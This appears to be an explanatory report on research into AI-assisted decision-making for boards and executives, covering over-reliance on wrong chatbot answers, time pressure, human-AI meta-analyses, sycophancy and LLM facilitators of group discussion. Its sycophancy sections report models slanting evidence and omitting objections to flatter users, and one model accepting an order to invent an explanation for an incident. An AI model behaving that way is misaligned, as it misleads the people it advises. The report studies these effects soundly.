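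In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in a control group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

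The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which helped. In the film experiment, pay raised accuracy with the model only from 9% to 16%, which suggests that pay alone may do little, though the two tasks were very different. If feedback is what makes people careful, that is a problem for boards, which get very little of it.

### How often does the model have to be right?

A model that misleads people when it is wrong can still be worth consulting if it is right often enough. In round figures, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and a wrong one lowered it by 15. If the model is right with probability p, access helps on average when

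25p > 15(1 − p)

This simplifies to 40p > 15, so the model must be right more than 37.5% of the time. With unrounded figures, the break-even point is about 36%.

A model could be wrong more often than right and still help, because people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. A bad answer does no further damage when the person would have got the problem wrong anyway.

The break-even point therefore rises as people's own judgement improves. The same calculation for the third experiment gives very different results with and without pay and feedback:

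| | Accuracy alone | With a correct chatbot | With a wrong chatbot | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The last two break-even points are rough, because each person in the third experiment answered only one problem without the chatbot. Still, motivated people with feedback resisted wrong answers better but needed a more reliable model to break even, because they had less to gain from it. An experienced board that thinks hard about a business it knows well is probably closer to the bottom row than to the top one.

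The calculation also assumes that the model's mistakes fall on problems at random, as they did in the experiment. A real model may fail mostly on problems that people also get wrong, and would then do less damage than the figures imply. It would do more damage if it failed on problems that people would otherwise have solved. The experiment's mistakes were also unusually tempting, and people might notice odder ones more easily.

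Today's models would solve nearly all of these puzzles, so it clearly makes sense to use one for them. A board considering an acquisition has no list of correct answers from which to estimate p.

### When one mistake outweighs all the others

A model far above the break-even point can still leave a crisis team worse off, because the break-even point weights every mistake equally. Suppose an emergency committee makes 100 decisions during a flood. For 99 of them, such as where to send pumps, a wrong choice costs £1 million. For the other, whether to evacuate the town below a dam, it costs £500 million. The model is right about 95 decisions and wrong about five, including the evacuation.

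If the effects from Shaw and Nave's first experiment apply here, access to the model adds about 24 correct choices on the 95 decisions where the model is right and removes less than one on the four ordinary decisions where it is wrong. This saves the committee about £23 million. But access also makes the committee 15 percentage points more likely to make the wrong choice about the dam, which adds £75 million to the expected losses. Consulting the model therefore leaves the committee about £52 million worse off on average, even though it gets about 23 more decisions right. With these figures, access loses money on average whenever a mistake about the dam would cost more than about £154 million.

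If the model were right about the dam, the same reasoning would strongly favour using it, since access would make the committee 25 percentage points more likely to choose correctly there. The committee could also misjudge the dam without the model. The case for using the model depends on how it performs on the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, and an average over 100 decisions is very weak evidence of that. These decisions also tend to be rare and unusual, so the model's record on them is likely to be short or missing.

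Averages are also less useful to a board making one large acquisition, because it gets a single result, which could be far from the average. A company that makes thousands of small pricing decisions can absorb individual mistakes and still collect the average gain.

### Starting with the model, with and without time to think

The effect of a model also depends on when people consult it and how much time they have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested both with a task much closer to a governance body's work than puzzles are. They asked 393 online participants to act as members of a city council. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the town's water and offered to address the problem if the council dropped its lawsuits and gave up any future claims. Participants had to decide whether to accept and write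 an essay justifying their choice.

Participants had seven documents, including a government brochure on the chemical's toxicity, a leaked estimate of the clean-up costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder. Some had 30 minutes and others had 10, which had felt rushed in pilot tests. A GPT-4o chatbot with access to all the documents was available for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all.

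The score added points for valid arguments, references to documents and remarks on how far to trust a source. It deducted points for inventions, repetition and writing errors. The averages were as follows:

| Access to the model | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain from the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
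| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

People who had the model from the start did best when given 10 minutes and worst when given 30. This reversal is statistically strong (p < 0.001 for the interaction between access and time), but some of the individual comparisons are not. With 10 minutes, both groups that started with the model clearly beat the group that got it late, but their lead over people with no model could be due to chance. With 30 minutes, the gaps of about one point are only a trend. The firmest conclusion is that extra time helped people who began on their own far more than people who began with the model.

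With the longer time limit, people who had the model only in the first third and people who had it only in the last third both had 20 minutes without it. The first group gained much less from those minutes. Zhi and colleagues counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. Under the longer limit, this number was 0.28 higher among people who had the model first and 1.80 higher among those who had it last. The early users seem to have anchored on what the chatbot gave them, although the experiment didn't measure anchoring directly.

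People with 30 minutes and continuous access to a model also remembered less of the documents than people with no model, and correctly judged the trustworthiness of fewer of them (34% against 44%). In a real council, members who can't remember the evidence will struggle to answer a colleague's question about it, even if their written statement is good.

Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the model only at the end wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, though they made about as many arguments. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer, then added an average of about two arguments in its favour that had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. One participant read the documents, made a decision and wrote the essay before asking the chatbot for pros and cons. With 10 minutes, however, people who got the model late had the lowest average of any group,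 and 38% of them reported that they couldn't use it effectively.

Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between the conditions, so a board couldn't rely on its members to notice the effect. The score measured the quality of the argument, not whether the town should have taken the deal. A longer list of valid points can help a council explain its decision, but it doesn't guarantee a better choice.

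Thirty minutes was generous for seven short documents, since pilot participants with no time limit took about 20 minutes. The time people have relative to the amount of material is probably what matters. Directors who receive a 400-page board book the night before a meeting may be closer to the 10-minute condition than to the 30-minute one, even if the decision is weeks away.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per problem. This time pressure lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. The rushed participants did not consult the chatbot more often, but those who did had trouble telling good answers from bad. They followed 67.4% of its correct answers and 72.3% of its wrong ones.

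Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, a time limit also seems to lower the break-even point, from about 44% to about 35%. These people had chosen to use the chatbot, so the comparison with everyone's unaided accuracy is only approximate. Still, the drop fits the council experiment, because a rushed team reasons less well on its own and so loses less by relying on the model. The same team would also struggle to catch a disastrous answer about the dam.

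### More considerations, but the same choice

A model can change how people see a problem without improving their decision. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, in the journal *Strategy Science*, describes an online experiment with 348 people who had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. They watched pitch videos for two start-ups on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, one that made a water filter bottle and succeeded, and one that made a charging and storage product for power sockets and failed. Participants listed each company's pros and cons and picked the one they expected to do better. Some had a GPT-4o chatbot, and some had only three minutes to evaluate each company.

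Without a time limit, people with the chatbot covered an average of 9.4 categories across the two companies, such as costs, marketing and market size, compared with 4.1 for people without it. The chatbot users listed fewer points within each category, so their analysis was broader but shallower. With the time limit, the difference in breadth was much smaller, at 4.2 categories with the chatbot and 3.2 without it.

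Part of the increase came from the experiment's design. The researchers instructed the chatbot to organise its pros and cons by the same kinds of strategic criteria they later used to measure breadth, so people who copied its list would score well on breadth even if they hadn't thought about the problem any differently.

Without a time limit, 62% of people picked the right company without the chatbot and 66% did with it. With a time limit, the shares were 54% and 65%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the groups were too small to detect a moderate benefit. For people with a time limit, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 25. The experiment also used only one pair of companies, so it provides little evidence about foresight in general.

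The side effects were clearer. People with the chatbot reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their analysis, whether or not they had a time limit. They also felt more rushed, even with no time limit. An overwhelmed crisis team that asks a model for help might end up with even more to read.

### Do people and AI together beat either alone?

Most of these experiments compared people who had a model with people who didn't. A board might also want to know whether it would do better to leave a judgement entirely to the model. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined both comparisons in two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. They measured differences in standard deviations to combine tasks scored in different ways.

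A 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the result depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own.

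*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone at making decisions, but did better at creating content. Drafting scenarios is closer to creating content, while choosing whether to build the desalination plant is a decision. However, the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall gain or loss.

The October 2026 analysis covers only generative AI, which includes language models, and shares almost no studies with the earlier one. It relied mostly on AI agents to find 420 suitable papers and extract 1,955 results from them. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than roughly 70% of people without it. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

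Combinations again did worse than the better performer alone, this time by 0.35. Only 54 experiments had tested the AI by itself, and leaving out the most unusual results reduced the gap to 0.20. The comparison also puts combinations at a disadvantage because the researchers identified the better performer after seeing the results, while a board has to decide in advance whether to trust itself or the model. Picking the higher of two uncertain averages also slightly overstates the better performer's score.

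These results can be consistent with Shaw and Nave's, even though people who accept most of what a good model tells them should do nearly as well as the model. People can ignore a model's good answers and accept its bad ones on the same task, as the puzzle solvers did when they didn't open a chatbot that would have answered correctly. Telling a board to trust the model more, or less, would fix one of these errors and worsen the other.

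Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, and that people gained more when the AI explained its answer. These are patterns across studies that differed in many other ways, so dividing the work or explaining answers may not have caused the improvement. Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its wrong answers too, and people still accepted most of them.

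Paid online participants also gained less from AI than other people did. The council and start-up experiments and Shaw and Nave's third experiment used only such participants, so directors might benefit more than those results suggest. Directors also know things that the model doesn't, which makes dividing the work with it more promising for them. If a company is considering buying a competitor, the model could estimate how often similar mergers lose a major customer, while a director phones the competitor's largest customer.

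## Does the model tell leaders what they want to hear?

Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave its planted wrong answers regardless of what the user believed. A sycophantic model errs towards the user's view, where the user is least likely to look for mistakes. Current models tend to err this way. Yet in a large experiment on a wide range of choices, people who talked to an agreeable chatbot moved away from their first inclination and made smaller errors than people who had no chatbot. It is much less clear whether a chief executive and a board would benefit in the same way.

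### Where the agreement comes from

Developers train language models partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, this training can reward agreement itself. *PARROT* (2025) summarises the best-known evidence, an analysis of about 15,000 comparisons by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. An answer's agreement with the user's beliefs made people about 6% more likely to choose it.

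Human approval may explain less of the model's tendency to agree than this account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. In one from Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, with annotators from five countries, the shares were almost equal (15.8% and 14.3%). The preference for agreement was also often strongest where the user was right.

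Automated grading may add to the problem, because developers also use models to score answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working at Meta, had a model write grading rules for 20 qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on such rules, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% after training on rules that favoured the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to cause inappropriate agreement, so the result supports the mechanism but is weak evidence of how large the effect usually is.

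Many assistants also keep a profile of the user. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The rise was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 48%, so which model an organisation chooses probably matters more than whether it turns the profile off.

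### One question, worded two ways

Sycophancy is easiest to notice when the model openly endorses the plan. It is much harder to notice when the model leaves out an objection, because every sentence in the answer may be true. A model may also drop a sound objection when the user pushes back without offering new facts, or it may express as much certainty as the user does.

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) points out that a model can validate a user without changing its judgement. Praise such as "great question" does a chief executive little harm if the assessment that follows is frank.

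Suppose a board is considering buying a competitor for £400 million. The company secretary might ask a model, "Should we buy this company?" The chief executive might write, "I'm strongly leaning towards buying this company, because the savings look compelling. Does that make sense?" Both attach the same papers. The invented answers below show how the emphasis could change.

| In the papers | Answer to the company secretary | Answer to the chief executive |
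|---|---|---|
| One customer provides 30% of the competitor's sales, and its contract ends next year | Comes first, with advice to speak to the customer before bidding | Comes last, as something to monitor after the deal |
| Management expects to save £20 million a year by merging plants | A figure to check, since management produced it | The main reason to buy |
| The board's last two acquisitions lost money | A reason to ask what is different this time | Missing |
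| Conclusion | Not until the customer's plans are known | Yes, the logic is sound |

The chief executive didn't ask for a one-sided case, and a director who checked the second answer line by line against the papers would find no false statements.

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how often a model agrees with the user. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a test on topics where a model tended to agree with whichever of two opposing stances the user took. The model agreed 93% of the time when the prompt was framed as a casual chat between friends, 5% with neutral framing, and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. Board papers rarely read like a chat with a friend, so wording would probably make less difference for a real board.

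*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites a study in which models gave up their first answer for the user's in 58.2% of cases when users objected. This is less worrying than it sounds, because changing an answer after an objection is often sensible. Batista and Griffiths (2026) note in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that the change turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 14.7% of cases in the same study. *SWAY* (2026) reports that objections citing a source worked best, so a director who cites a bankers' report may be especially likely to change the model's answer, whatever the report actually contains.

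Studies measure sycophancy in different ways, so their percentages are hard to compare. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five methods, from asking the model "Are you sure?" to inventing a biography for the user. None of the studies it reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic.

### An agreeable chatbot that moved people away from their first view

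An answer slanted toward what the user wants to hear does harm only if it leads to a worse decision. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* with about 1,500 American adults. Each participant faced ten of 30 decisions, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing $3 with a stranger. They read the task, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes to a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The user's first message to the chatbot normally stated their leaning.

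The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning and 38% opposed it. It also agreed with and flattered users in all 30 tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, and every one raised more supporting arguments than opposing ones. They found no significant trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

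The gap between the choices of participants who leaned in opposite directions was about 1.03 standard deviations without the chatbot and 0.81 with it, a difference of 0.22. Both groups moved by about the same amount. If this tilt had governed people's choices, the gap would have been wider with the chatbot. The estimated gap was narrower with the chatbot in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the pattern was similar for moral and non-moral decisions and for simple and complex ones.

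Moving together isn't always an improvement, since a person's first inclination may be right. But on tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also reduced people's errors slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. Part of the overall effect of 0.22 may be noise, because three of the tasks had only two options, and random changes of mind on such tasks tend to pull the groups together. When the researchers used how sure people were of their choices on those three tasks, instead of the choices themselves, the overall effect fell to 0.13.

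Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have usually thought of the reasons for their own view already, so they learn more from the opposing 38%. A chief executive who has spent months on a deal would learn little from another argument for it but might learn something from one against it.

Another group of conversations used a more sycophantic chatbot, with one extra sentence in its instructions telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. The share of supporting arguments rose to 77%, and choices moved together by only 0.03 standard deviations, not significantly different from having no chatbot. So people were susceptible to sycophancy, and the extra sentence removed most of the benefit. The share of supporting arguments predicted this loss better than the amount of flattery did.

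Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% wrongly expected it to push people further apart. Only six predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring people's choices closer together and that sycophancy would work against this effect. Senior researchers did no better than junior ones.

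The decisions involved little or no money, and nobody's reputation depended on them. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm when a person's identity or ego is at stake.

### Quarrels and trust

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which the participants' egos were at stake. Each of 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own life with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. Half used a sycophantic chatbot, which endorsed the user's behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and the rest used one that was not sycophantic.

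People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their own behaviour as more justified, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. The effects on people's judgement were larger in a second experiment, in which 804 people read about someone else's quarrel and answered as if it were theirs. The sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person, another case of harm by omission.

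People also did not seem to notice the bias. Fortune (2026) reports that participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers as about equally objective. A chief executive who asks a model about a dispute with the finance director, or about whether to apologise to customers after a data leak, could easily mistake a sycophantic answer for a neutral opinion.

In the *Science* version of the same project, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, object that the human answers came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people like to argue. They therefore had people talk to a live adviser, either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, about how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. The model affirmed the user's plan in 87%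 of conversations and the human advisers did so in 47%, so the Reddit answers don't fully explain the difference.

People found the model more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the amounts they gave did not differ significantly whether they were advised by the model, a human or no one. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the users' perspective. A board that tests a model on a neutral question may therefore learn little about what the model will tell the chief executive.

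### How true evidence can mislead a careful person

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that a sycophantic model can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly, without saying anything false. This happens when the model chooses evidence to fit the person's hypothesis and the person assumes that the evidence is a fair sample.

Suppose a chief executive believes there is a 60% chance that an acquisition is sound. If it is sound, each new piece of evidence has an 80% chance of being favourable, and if it is unsound, a 40% chance. A fair adviser draws evidence from reality. A sycophantic one draws it as if the chief executive were right, so about 80% is favourable whatever the truth. After ten pieces, eight favourable and two not, the odds in favour of the deal have changed as follows:

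1.5 × (0.8 / 0.4)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.6)² ≈ 43

That is a confidence of about 98%, and the chief executive would reach it just as easily if the deal were terrible.

Now take many chief executives who start with the same information. Each picks a hypothesis with a probability equal to the belief it deserves, so 60% ask about a sound deal and 40% about an unsound one, and each receives evidence that fits. If h is any hypothesis, d₀ the original information and d₁ the new evidence, then on average

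E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Average belief is the same after the conversation as before. Individuals grow more certain, some that the deal is sound and others that it isn't, but as a group they are no closer to the truth.

To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

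| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed model did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses. A fifth version was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, but not told how to choose sequences. Its success rate was 11.8%. Here too, how the model selects evidence seems to matter more than flattery.

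The task was abstract and had low stakes. More of the people who saw random sequences dropped out before the final confidence rating, which makes that comparison a little less certain. But a board can make the same mistake by asking a model for examples of firms that succeeded with a plan like its own. Even if every example is real, the board will learn almost nothing from the list about how often such plans fail.

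### Why these results don't contradict each other

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the comparison groups, because an ordinary model can be better than no model and still be worse than a franker one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot, while Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a less sycophantic one. The more sycophantic of Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots left people's choices 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the other did. If they had compared only those two, they might well have published a warning.

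The studies also measured different things. Information helps people estimate a tax, and even a sycophantic model supplies some. Deciding whether to apologise depends more on how people see themselves, so a little reassurance may outweigh any new facts. In the number task, all the new evidence came from the model, while participants in the other study had a full description of each decision and heard some opposing arguments.

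The evidence is also mixed on whether people like sycophancy. Participants in the study of quarrels preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and enjoyable. The ordinary chatbot it was compared with was already agreeable, so people may want some validation, but not without limit.

An acquisition can raise both factual questions and personal disputes. How much merging two plants would save is a factual question, and even a mildly sycophantic model could well improve a chief executive's estimate. Whether the chief executive was right to pursue the deal for two years over a colleague's objections is closer to a personal dispute.

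### Models given flawed orders

Sometimes the user's instruction itself contains the mistake. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote 30 management scenarios and tested four models on them. Most of the study was about vague instructions, and only three of the scenarios contained flawed directives.

One involved a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide, and defined "broad market adoption" as 100 users in the first month. Another required the company to move half its bottle customers to tubes without losing any bottle sales. The last required inventing an explanation for an incident in order to meet a customer's deadline.

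| Directive | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurdly low target | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Impossible sales goal | Noted the flaw but tried to comply | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Invented explanation | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

Three of the four models refused to help with a lie, but three also accepted a target that made no sense. This is worrying for boards, which are more likely to receive a plan with a badly chosen target than an order to commit fraud. However, the table's 12 results are far too few to rank the models, and newer versions have since replaced most of them. The study also didn't check whether the models would have noticed the same flaws in a document they hadn't been told to follow. Accepting the low target may have been carelessness or ordinary obedience rather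 than sycophancy.

The full set of 30 scenarios produced a more general warning. When experts clarified the vague instructions, Gemini's average score for respecting the constraints rose from 3.2 to 4.5 out of 5, but its score for how easily a manager could act on the advice hardly changed. Advice built on guesses about what the manager meant looked just as ready to use. (Another model gave these scores, and its ratings of how usable the advice was matched human ratings only loosely.)

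### When the user is the most powerful person in the room

Leaders have good reasons to test an argument privately before announcing it. TechTarget cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders, in which 60% of executives regularly used AI to support their decisions. Using AI this way becomes a problem when a chief executive writes the prompt alone and shows colleagues only the answer.

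In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the person who read the answer had stated the leaning that shaped it, so they could discount it accordingly. Directors who see only the answer can't do this. In the example of the ten pieces of evidence, a director who knew the model had selected them to fit the chief executive's view would hardly change their mind. A director who took them for a fair sample would go from 60% to 98%, and so would the rest of the board. If each director had asked the model separately, the answers would at least have been slanted in different directions.

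The way a chief executive writes may make a model even more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. Someone used to getting their way may well sound closed to disagreement without meaning to.

It is less clear whether a job title alone has any effect. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a study in which users' claims of expertise changed sycophancy rates by no more than 4.4%. It argues that this study tested skill rather than rank, and that models may respond more to institutional authority, especially when the prompt attributes an opinion to a third person. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), a small Llama model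 deferred to a wrong claim 34% to 46% of the time when one authority backed it, and 61% to 62% when several did. A prompt that mentions the support of the finance director and two banks might have a similar effect, but the models tested were small open ones answering questions with known answers.

Human advisers also flatter powerful people. Those in the donation study were strangers with nothing to gain from agreeing, yet they affirmed nearly half of the plans and openly challenged only 3%. A deputy whose bonus depends on the chief executive might challenge even fewer. A model has no career to protect, so it could give franker advice than the deputy, particularly if someone other than the chief executive writes the prompt.

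Hardly anyone has tested any of this. The experiments described here used members of the public, who asked on their own behalf and read the answers themselves. None had a senior person ask a question and then pass only the answer to colleagues who had to decide.

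## What changes when a group, not one person, uses the model?

A board has several members partly because they know different things. The finance director knows how much cash is left, one non-executive has watched a similar merger fail, and another has heard that the competitor's largest customer is unhappy. A model can help by drawing this knowledge out, or do harm by giving everyone the same answer. In a recent experiment, groups agreed on the right answer much more often when a model steered their discussion, but mostly because they agreed more often in general.

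### How groups waste what their members know

Psychologists use the hidden profile task to study how groups pool information. A group must choose the best of several options. Its members share some facts, and each also has facts that nobody else has. The group can identify the best option only by combining these facts. In the classic version, the facts each member starts with point to an inferior option, and groups usually choose it.

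*Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) reviews why this happens. Common facts come up more often because more people can mention them. Suppose each of five directors has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all five know has a 92% chance of coming up (1 − 0.6⁵), compared with 40% for a fact that only one knows. Colleagues can also confirm a common fact, which makes it seem more accurate and relevant. And people tend to spend the discussion negotiating between their initial preferences, when hardly anyone initially preferred the best option.

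Better discussion is not always enough for a group to decide well, because people rate facts that support their initial preference more highly than facts that contradict it. To isolate this effect, Faulmüller and colleagues had people read all the facts alone, without discussion. They estimate that almost half of groups would still fail if the members exchanged every fact and coordinated perfectly. A director who already favours an acquisition may hear about an unhappy customer and find the story unconvincing.

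### A facilitator model that did not know the answer

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether a facilitator model could help. They recruited 414 people online, put them in 138 groups of three and asked each group to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings, for qualities such as teaching and funding. Everyone could see four of these, and each member could also see two that the others couldn't. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, which they saw as follows:

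| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Participant 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The group together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, a shared facilitator posted messages that everyone could see. In the rest, each member had a private facilitator whose messages went only to them.

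Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful each would be at that moment. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a short message of that type:

- A summary listed the ratings that members had mentioned so far and counted the exceptional ones for each candidate.
- A nudge encouraged a quiet member to contribute.
- A devil's advocate message made the case for a different candidate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

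If someone posted while the model was writing a message, the system discarded the message so that it wouldn't interrupt with something out of date. The model received only what people typed, not the ratings.

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for the right candidate. With each kind of facilitator, 26 of 46 groups did (56.5%). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022 for each), but the size of the benefit is uncertain with so few groups.

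A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and they earned a bonus only if they did so. Córdova and colleagues also report how much the facilitators raised the odds of a unanimous vote for any candidate. Those odds ratios imply the following results:

| | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 | 8 | 23 |
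| Private facilitators | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 |

Groups that agreed were right 65% of the time without a facilitator and 69% with one, which is hardly different. The facilitators mainly turned split votes into unanimous ones. About three quarters of the additional unanimous votes were for the right candidate, compared with the one third that guessing would produce, so the facilitators did help. Slightly more groups also agreed on a wrong candidate, although that could be chance. Wrong agreement matters because a board that agrees on a bad acquisition will probably sign the contract, whereas a split board may ask for more information.

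The two kinds of facilitator seem to have worked in different ways. Each candidate had six ratings that only one member could see. Groups without a facilitator mentioned an average of 1.7 of these for the right candidate, compared with 2.3 for groups with a shared facilitator. Private facilitators had no clear effect on this number (1.9), but their groups repeated commonly known ratings about half as often. Participants preferred the shared facilitator on seven of eight survey questions, and some with private facilitators disliked that each member was getting different messages. Directors might well object too, since nobody could see how the model was influencing a colleague.

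Córdova and colleagues tested all three interventions together, so nobody knows which helped. The summaries may have mattered most, because they counted exactly what determined the right answer. The shared facilitator's instructions also listed the subjects on which each member had private ratings. A board could tell a model that the finance director knows about cash, but not which member has heard a rumour about a customer.

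The participants were strangers who typed to each other for about eight minutes and had no shared history or rank. Their task had a right answer, and they knew the rule for finding it. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that a facilitator may not help when there is no decisive fact to uncover.

### More facts, but no better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reported a less encouraging result from an earlier and larger experiment. In it, 281 groups of five had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. There were 30 facts about the cities, and each member saw only some of them. If each good fact counts as 1 and each bad one as −1, the city of Eldoron scored 6 and its nearest rival, Myloria, scored 2. But Myloria looked best on the facts each member had.

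Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either an untrained sixth participant or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than groups with no help. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the groups with no help.

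Even so, only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of those with no help and 30% of those with a human facilitator. Chance could explain these differences, but there is no sign that the model improved the decision. If the groups with GPT-4o had simply added up the facts they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron, so most had shared enough information, but many didn't follow it. Their choices depended much more on what they heard about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, than on what they heard about Eldoron, as Faulmüller and colleagues' work would predict.

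Córdova and colleagues' facilitators may have done better because they ran on a newer model, spoke only when a message seemed useful and sometimes argued against the favourite. GPT-4o's messages in the earlier study averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators, and some participants found them repetitive or felt rushed. The easier hiring task may also have helped. Each member initially favoured a different candidate, so one of them already favoured the right one, and everyone knew how to score the candidates.

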